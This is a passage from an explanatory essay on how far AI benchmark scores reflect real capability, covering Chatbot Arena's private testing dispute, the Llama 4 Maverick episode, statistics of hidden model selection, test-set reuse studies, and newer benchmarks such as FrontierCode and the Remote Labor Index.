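Luck contributes less to the winning score when the versions differ, because the winner is usually one of the better versions. New votes would remove the luck but not the real gain. That gain means only that voters prefer the version, perhaps for its friendly tone.

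Even a real gain can mislead people about how good a laboratory is at building models. Suppose two laboratories are equally good at it, but one tests ten versions and the other tests one. The first laboratory's published model should lead by about 32 points, and nearly all of that lead would be real. A customer would be right to pick that model, but wrong to infer that the first laboratory had better methods.

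### Private tests before Llama 4

To find out who was testing unreleased models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had trained them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. A separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from university laboratories.

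These counts are based on the models' descriptions of themselves, and the researchers could not identify 14 other models. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models, so its count was probably higher than usual. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

The study's best-known number, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, comes from a simulation that drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200. An appendix gives a gain of 50 points from 20 versions. The first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the spread the researchers assumed. LMArena, as the site's operators then called themselves, made this objection in *Feedback on Figure 7*.

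Singh and colleagues also ran two experiments on the live site. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores had margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, so luck could explain the gap. Because the copies were identical, luck was the only possible explanation, but a developer could still have published the higher score. LMArena's better point is that the official ranks take the margins into account, so a gap like this might not have changed the model's rank.

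The margins also suggest that the copies had received few votes, since a margin of 27 points corresponds to about 640 votes by the formula above. After 640 votes, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 21 points from luck, twice as much as after 3,000 votes.

The second experiment used two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. If that gap were typical, the best of ten versions would score about 52 points above the average one. That difference would reflect both luck and real differences between the versions. One pair is a poor basis for an estimate, but it suggests that 100 points is too high.

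LMArena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table. The two sides were largely measuring different things. LMArena counted only the gain from luck, and argued that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues counted the whole advantage of testing many versions, because it can let a developer overtake a rival whose models are better on average.

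### Access to visitors' questions

Private tests also let developers collect visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of the comparisons the researchers collected, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

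LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count open-weight and fully open-source models separately. Together, those two categories make up 38.6%.

Developers can use old questions to prepare for new ones. Of the questions Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. GPT-4o judged the answers.

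| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The abstract describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. The same rise in human votes would be worth about 200 points on the site. LMArena objects that the experiment, which used a fixed set of questions and no human votes, does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard. ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's rankings, but that correlation was measured across models that had not all been trained on the site's data.

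Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gain was narrow. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended requests without learning more facts for a multiple-choice test. Testing on requests from another chat service would have been a better comparison.

Retiring models can distort the ranking too. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, but the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% in under two years, so a retired model's score reflects an older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others. Singh and colleagues also cite research showing that people can rig votes cheaply by working out which anonymous model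 wrote each answer.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of the model took second place on Chatbot Arena. People who tried the released model were puzzled because it seemed worse than some lower-ranked models. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* connects the second-place result to the 27 private tests.

The version on the leaderboard differed from the released one and was labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and promised to update its rules.

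The main problem here, more than luck, was that people who downloaded Maverick didn't get the customised version that was tested. Voters may really have preferred that version, so its score could have been accurate for it.

### LMArena's reply and the rules in 2026

LMArena denied that it had favored large laboratories. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that its policy was unstated. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* had described anonymous tests of unreleased models since March 2024, but LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear.

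LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would only partly remove the gain from luck if the old votes still counted. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of that gain would remain, or about 9 of the 14 points from choosing among 50 identical versions. A developer that tested exactly ten versions would avoid the label.

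The main complaint was that developers could privately test several versions of a model and hide the scores of those they didn't release. LMArena answered that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the possibility that a developer could test dozens of versions and release the one that scored highest. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. They still listed private testing first among their findings when they presented the study at NeurIPS.

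The company now calls itself Arena. Its rules, which Arena (2026) last updated in April, require developers to confirm in writing that the version they tested is the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. A score stays preliminary until the public release, and the developer must provide access to the model for at least 30 days. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

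These rules would have prevented the Maverick episode if Meta had followed them, but they don't stop companies from testing many versions and publishing the best. Arena still invites companies to test versions under codenames, and presents this as a way for visitors to influence which ones "move forward".

Arena also has a financial reason to keep the developers it ranks happy, though there is no evidence here that payments have changed a ranking. It sells AI laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of visitors' feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard and that paid evaluations bring in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform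 Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tested, so they cannot work out how much of a published score is due to luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before luck alone might explain a published lead.

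They first divide the lead by its standard error, the standard deviation of the lead's random error, and treat the lead as supported if the result is above 1.645. If a developer tested only one version and it was no better than the rival, a lead that large would occur less than 5% of the time.

Now suppose the developer tested k versions, none of them better than the rival. If the luck in each version's lead were independent, the chance that at least one would lead by z standard errors or more would be

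1 − Φ(z)^k

A lead of 2.61 standard errors has a 0.45% chance of arising by luck if only one version was tested. The chance rises to 4.9% with 11 hidden versions and 5.3% with 12, so the lead remains significant at the 5% level with up to 11.

Versions of the same model rarely have independent scores on a fixed benchmark, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. Testing another similar version therefore adds less chance of a lucky high score, so a lead can survive more versions. Yang and Chen calculate the maximum number a lead can survive for each assumed minimum correlation between the versions' scores. If the correlation is at least 0.56, the lead of 2.61 standard errors survives up to 17 versions. This limit drops to 8 after they allow for uncertainty in the other quantities they estimated.

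The right correlation is hard to guess. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. The typical correlation across individual answers was about 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores it was only 0.46, because GSM8K has fewer questions and contributed 91% of the random variation. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole MMLU subjects as the random sample instead of individual questions.

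Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 failed the 5% test, even assuming each developer had tested only one version. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Nearly all of these leads were therefore too small to distinguish from luck, even without hidden testing.

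The table shows the three leads that passed and two from a later edition of the leaderboard. It uses 27 hidden versions because Meta had that many on Chatbot Arena. Where the method needs a correlation, it is assumed to be at least 0.56.

| Edition and rank | Lead in standard errors | Survives 27 hidden versions? |
|---|---|---|
| First edition, 1st | 2.61 | No |
| First edition, 2nd | 3.26 | Yes |
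| First edition, 3rd | 1.81 | No, fails from 3 |
| Later edition, 1st | 2.44 | No |
| Later edition, 4th | 3.01 | Yes |

With 27 versions tested, the first-place lead in the first edition would pass the test only if the versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after the full adjustment. Nobody knows how many private versions these developers tested. Public records show that organisations submitted an average of six models each to the leaderboard, and 3.2% submitted at least 27. A lead that fails the test may still be real, because failing shows only that luck and selection could explain the lead.

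The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of versions before seeing any scores. A developer who uses each result to design the next version could gain more than the calculation allows for.

Hidden versions should have a larger effect on Chatbot Arena, because each model's score comes from different votes. In a public set of 135,632 votes, Yang and Chen found almost no correlation between the random errors in the scores of models from the same developer, though they did not reproduce the site's exact method. Most neighbouring models near the top were within 1.4 standard errors of each other, too close to separate even without hidden testing. The top two models, both from the same developer, were 2.47 standard errors apart. By the formula for independent versions, that gap would be too small to separate them if there were eight hidden versions.

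## Whether benchmark scores still track what models can do

Leaked questions, practice in a test's format and hidden trials can all make a benchmark score rise more than the model's ability does. All three now happen, and researchers disagree about how much the scores still show about what models can do.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, take the most sceptical position. They believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, so they need another explanation for rising scores, and they argue that developers have become good at optimising for benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and the private tests on Chatbot Arena. They note that leading models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was new, though they acknowledge that the newer tasks were harder. The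 comparison was already out of date when they wrote, because the best score on SWE-bench Pro had passed 80%. They concede that a compromised benchmark can't show that a capability is absent.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a milder complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked. They blame contamination, optimisation pressure and saturation (scores so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models), and write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Neither publication reports new measurements.

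Moritz Hardt, who worked on the equal-preparation experiments, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models usually does. Researchers built a dataset, ImageNot, to differ as much as possible from ImageNet, the most influential image benchmark, in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

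Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Many language benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tasks. Model A beats B on the first two tasks and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average position of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models join. Both lose to A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A's average worsens to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed.

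### New test sets for old image benchmarks

The best evidence that a benchmark can still rank models correctly after heavy use comes from image recognition. ImageNet tests whether a model can name what a photograph shows. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same public test images for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and period as the originals, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The table shows results for five of the models they tested on both the old and new images.

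| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which wiped out about five years of progress, but the order barely changed. The changes near the top involved models whose scores were too close to separate anyway. A simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

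new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the original images brought 1.11 points on the new ones, and the later models lost the least accuracy. This is hard to explain if researchers had mainly learned the quirks of the old test, because the later models came after more years of tuning and should then have lost the most. Chance can't explain the drop either, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. The most likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. When the new test included only the easiest images from the pool, the models scored almost as well as on the original test.

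"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and each extra point a model scored on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new one. The 1.69 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the best model already scored 98.4% on the old test and had little room to pull ahead there.

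Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset, randomly divides each contest's test questions into two parts, so neither should be systematically harder. It shows contestants their scores on one part throughout the contest and uses the other to pick the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, one of which drew more than 35,000 entries. In most contests, the scores contestants saw were at most slightly inflated. Even among the top entries, the inflation was typically less than one percentage point.

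The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a split that wasn't random. One contest had only 90 public questions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against overuse. Current programming benchmarks have far fewer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and DeepSWE has 113. The researchers also chose not to analyse changes in rank, because contestants with nearly equal scores swap places by luck. Their study therefore mainly shows that score levels held up, while the ImageNet study shows that the ranking of models did.

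In both cases, researchers knew and controlled the models' training data. Language models learn from much of the public web, so these results are weak evidence about them.

### How many models one test can compare

Statistical theory gives a limit on how far a score can be from the truth if developers choose their models without looking at any test results. Suppose a benchmark's n items are a random sample of the tasks that matter. For one model, the chance that its score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For k models, the chance that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives

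ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 100 models, 500 items and δ = 0.05, this is √(8.29 / 1,000), or about 9 percentage points. There is at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores are within about 9 points of their true values.

| Models tested | Limit with 500 items | Limit with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 11.4 points | 2.5 points |

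The number of models matters much less than the number of items. But this result assumes that researchers don't look at earlier scores when they decide what to try next, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is unrealistic.

That feedback can greatly inflate a score. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. They reverse every set that scores below 50%, then answer each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets. The result should score about 64% on those questions, although it would get only half of any new ones right. With 1,000 random sets, it should score about 87%. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) explains that, in the worst case, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the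 number of submissions and n is the number of questions. Testing 100 times as many models can therefore multiply the error by ten, unless the score reaches its maximum first. For models chosen in advance, the same increase raises the limit on the error only from 9.1 to 11.4 points.

Real developers have done much better than this, partly because they are trying to build useful models. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that, in the contests they studied, making real progress was easier than substantially exploiting the test set. Similar models also share mistakes, which leaves less room for luck, as it does in best-of-N selection. Having more possible answers to each question helps too, as with ImageNet's many categories. Feldman and Hardt prove that this reduces the worst possible error.

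Organisers can also reveal less. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) analyses a leaderboard that gives contestants a new score only when they clearly beat their previous best, and shows that the best score stays reasonably accurate even after a very large number of attempts. However, the guarantee needs a large test. Halving the error it allows takes about eight times as many test items, compared with four times for models chosen in advance.

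This mathematics does not account for leaked answers. The score of a model that has memorised the benchmark can be wrong by far more than 9 points, even if its developer tests it only once.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Benchmarks agree fairly well about which models are best. They would probably disagree more often if each mostly measured how well a developer had gamed it. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order, close to the 76% that Zhang and colleagues found before they gave their models equal preparation. Benchmarks on different subjects agree almost as well as those on the same subject.

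This probably overstates how well benchmarks separate current rivals. Epoch notes that some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test can separate a 2019 model from a 2025 one. But a customer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other. The launch table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page has scores for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on seven benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra leads on three and Gemini 4 Carbon on four.

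Epoch also combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, but some of that agreement is automatic because the index is partly built from those benchmarks.

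The curve also shows why a nearly perfect score is a poor measure of capability. When capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, even a large gain adds only a fraction of a point to the score. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post that uses a simplified version of this model, gives an example in which a score of 95% leaves about five times as much uncertainty about an AI model's capability as a score in the middle of the range.

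Terminal-Bench is a real example. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, compares the company's SWE-2 model with six others. On version 2.1, SWE-2 came first with 92.8%, and five others scored between 88.3% and 91.4%. On the much harder version 4, SWE-2 came fourth with 27.3%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap of about 30 points between SWE-2 and GPT-6 Astra was not visible in the scores on the older, saturated version. SWE-2 might also have been better prepared for that version, but saturation alone could produce this result.

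Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a statistical method to look for common patterns in a table of benchmark scores, and finds that a single pattern accounts for about half of the variation. Even strong agreement between benchmarks could have two explanations. A single underlying ability may improve everything a model does, or the abilities may be separate but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. In the second case, high scores would be weak evidence of how well a model does a task that no developer had worked on.

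A second, weaker pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. They were relatively good at operating a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on computer use. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for separate abilities. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which can make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. Other researchers have found three main abilities instead of one, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. A better test would measure models on an unusual task that nobody had trained them for, but outsiders can't be sure which tasks qualify.

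### Code that passes tests but maintainers reject

Models can be less useful than their benchmark scores suggest, even when different benchmarks give similar results. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, code only has to pass the tests. In a real project, the maintainers who decide which changes to accept also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

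Because that 68% reflects how much maintainers disagree with past decisions, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks, and their adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points lower. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

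The gap may be slightly overstated. METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as unacceptable. Maintainers who checked a small sample of these found a good fix in only one of 27 tasks, but OpenAI found that overly strict tests are a common problem in such benchmarks. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might have solved many of the problems.

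The gap shows that a score of 60% does not mean a model can do 60% of a maintainer's work. The gap alone isn't evidence for Campbell's law, because the tests never measured readability and would have missed it even if nobody had cared about the scores. A gap that widened as developers competed on the benchmark would be better evidence. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap was growing.

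### FrontierCode

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project would accept a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for judging solutions. Some criteria are blockers, which any acceptable change has to meet. A solution that fails a blocker gets zero. Otherwise, it earns points for quality on the remaining criteria.

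The standards can be strict. One task asked for a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of long warnings and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function could have split the messages.

A FrontierCode score depends on both how many solutions pass every blocker and how many points those solutions earn, so it isn't the share of changes that a project would accept. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0 in November 2026, according to Anthropic. It would get that score if 60% of its solutions passed every blocker and those solutions earned an average of 82% of the points. Automatic tests and language models apply the maintainers' criteria to each solution, so the score measures human judgement only indirectly.

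Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on the new version of the benchmark and on version 1.1. The new tasks come from more projects, require larger changes and have stricter criteria.

| Model | Score on 1.1 | Rank on 1.1 | Score on 2.0 | Rank on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
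| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |

Every score fell, as expected on a harder test, but 24 of the 28 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Three of the four changes involved SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which dropped from third to sixth. When Cognition launched SWE-2 in September, it advertised a score on version 1.1 within a point of Fable 5.1's, but Fable 5.1 leads SWE-2 by 8.5 points on version 2.0.

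SWE-2 fell behind its rivals on the new version mainly because Kimi K3 did too. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of that training carried over to new tasks. This explains the result better than the possibility that SWE-2 had been trained for the old version. The further training could still be specific to Cognition's way of grading, which both versions share.

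### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Leading models were already solving most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a high score on that benchmark did not mean that a model could complete most freelance projects.

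By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%. Models still fail on most of the projects, but the rise suggests that higher scores on other benchmarks came with real gains in the ability to do paid work.

How much a model's score improves between versions depends heavily on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, the score rose from 65.6% to 74.2%. A customer who looked only at the exam would have expected a much smaller improvement in freelance work.

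FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index are becoming selection targets. Anthropic cited FrontierCode when it launched Fable 5, and both benchmarks when it launched Fable 5.2. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, which should limit leaks, but it lets any developer have a model evaluated. Developers can still train models on similar tasks or submit many versions. As companies advertise these scores, future gains will be weaker evidence of usefulness than early gains were.

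### Mathematics problems without known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

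A rise of more than 90 points in 14 months might make a sceptic suspect leaked answers, because the problems have known solutions and developers could have trained on similar ones. An unsolved problem has no answer to leak. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how he found it with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day. Unlike Chatbot Arena voters, Lean's checker can't be swayed by persuasive writing.

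According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved another famous conjecture in December by constructing counterexamples. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says, roughly, that a four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere must also be an ordinary sphere in its finer geometry.

These results are strong evidence that most of the rise in mathematics scores was real, because systems that had only memorised answers could not have solved either problem. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, made six weeks before the Riemann proof, that properly renewed tests would show machines failing on material that was not in their training data.

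The proofs don't confirm the exact scores or the ranking of models. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6%, produced neither proof. A proof shows what a system can do at its best, while a benchmark measures how often it succeeds. People hear much more about the open problems AI solves than about those it tries and fails to solve, which is similar to publishing only the best of many test results. Alpöge also guided the approach for part of the work, so the Riemann proof doesn't show what Claude can do alone.

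Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof, so a developer can let a model practise on a huge number of problems and reward only correct answers. No comparable check exists for whether a company's strategy is wise or a legal argument will persuade a judge. The Riemann proof is evidence that models are improving at those skills too if one general ability improves them all, but progress in mathematics is little evidence of that if abilities are largely separate. The agreement between benchmarks isn't enough to determine which is true.

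FrontierCS 2 gives programming a partial equivalent of an open problem. Researchers at Berkeley removed the most important code from the software behind 48 published computer science papers and asked AI agents to write something better. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks (58%), with five hours for each and no internet access. A model may remember the published code, but copying it isn't enough to pass. The ranking of models is less reliable, because with only 48 tasks the margin of error on Opus 5.5's score is about 14 points either way. GPT-6 Astra's 22 successes therefore don't show that it is worse than Opus 5.5.

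### Longer tasks

METR also tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

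Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's estimate. The two figures needn't match, because the tasks changed and progress may have sped up.

A time horizon has no maximum score, so it avoids the problem that made FrontierMath Tier 4 useless for comparing the best models. But measuring it requires ever longer tasks and people who time themselves doing them. It also gives no information about the tasks a model fails at, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs.

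The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check, so it may overstate how much of the models' work people would accept, as SWE-bench Verified scores did. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the whole trend is unlikely to come from better performance on automatic checks. But METR's study of maintainers stopped at models from 2025, which had far shorter horizons. A typical task in that study changed about 17 lines, and a maintainer has many more reasons to reject a day's work than a change that small.

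## How far the comparison between citations and benchmarks holds

The history of citation metrics suggests several predictions about benchmarks, and there is now enough evidence on AI to check them.

Behaviour should change soon after the stakes rise, as it did in Italy within a few years of the new promotion rules. AI developers began preparing their models for benchmark-style questions, but this only weakly supports the comparison because nobody can say when benchmark scores began to matter.

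The change should be largest where the incentive is strongest. In Italy, self-citation rose most among professors who still had to qualify for promotion. On Chatbot Arena, researchers found many private versions from Meta and none from universities. The Arena finding fits this pattern, although universities also have fewer models to test.

A few extreme cases should distort the top of a ranking but leave the broad order informative. Editors lifted their own journal to first place in applied mathematics, and a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena. The order of models on ImageNet, however, barely changed when researchers tested them on new photographs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says it is unclear why rankings stay reliable when benchmarks are reused so heavily. The preparation that put newer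 language models ahead was common practice, not the work of a few cheats, so the prediction is wrong in that respect.

Finally, a measure that nobody had a reason to raise should reveal the inflation. Citations to older articles revealed it for the applied mathematics journal. New or disguised questions have revealed it for several AI models, though the leading models showed little or no drop on GSM1k, a set of new problems in school mathematics.

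The predictions are fairly accurate, but anyone who thinks that people respond to rewards would make them. They don't show how large the inflation will be, which depends on how citations and benchmarks differ.

### Differences between citations and benchmarks

The most important difference is that a developer can train a model directly on a benchmark's questions. A citation has to come from a paper, and someone has to write that paper or persuade its author. In *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct*, Biagioli and Lippman write that citation gaming takes place around papers instead of in their content, and usually involves groups, such as editors who agree to cite one another's journals. Every extra person could reveal the scheme, and the citations stay on public record. Training on a single file of questions and answers can raise a model's score on a whole test without accomplices,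 and even without the developer noticing, so benchmark scores are easier to inflate quickly than citation counts.

Training for a benchmark can also improve the model itself, whereas an extra citation doesn't change the quality of a paper. Predictions about benchmarks based on citation metrics may therefore be too pessimistic.

Inflation is also easier to detect in benchmarks than in citation metrics. Testers can give a model new questions, reword the old ones or give its rivals the same preparation. Citation analysts cannot rerun the past 20 years of science without impact factors to see whom researchers would have cited. They can only count the existing citations differently, for example over another period.

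Many benchmark tasks have answers that a person or a computer can check, while researchers who study scientific quality have to rely on stand-ins such as awards and expert opinion. This makes benchmark scores more trustworthy in mathematics and programming than in work that requires human judgment. Even in programming, though, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

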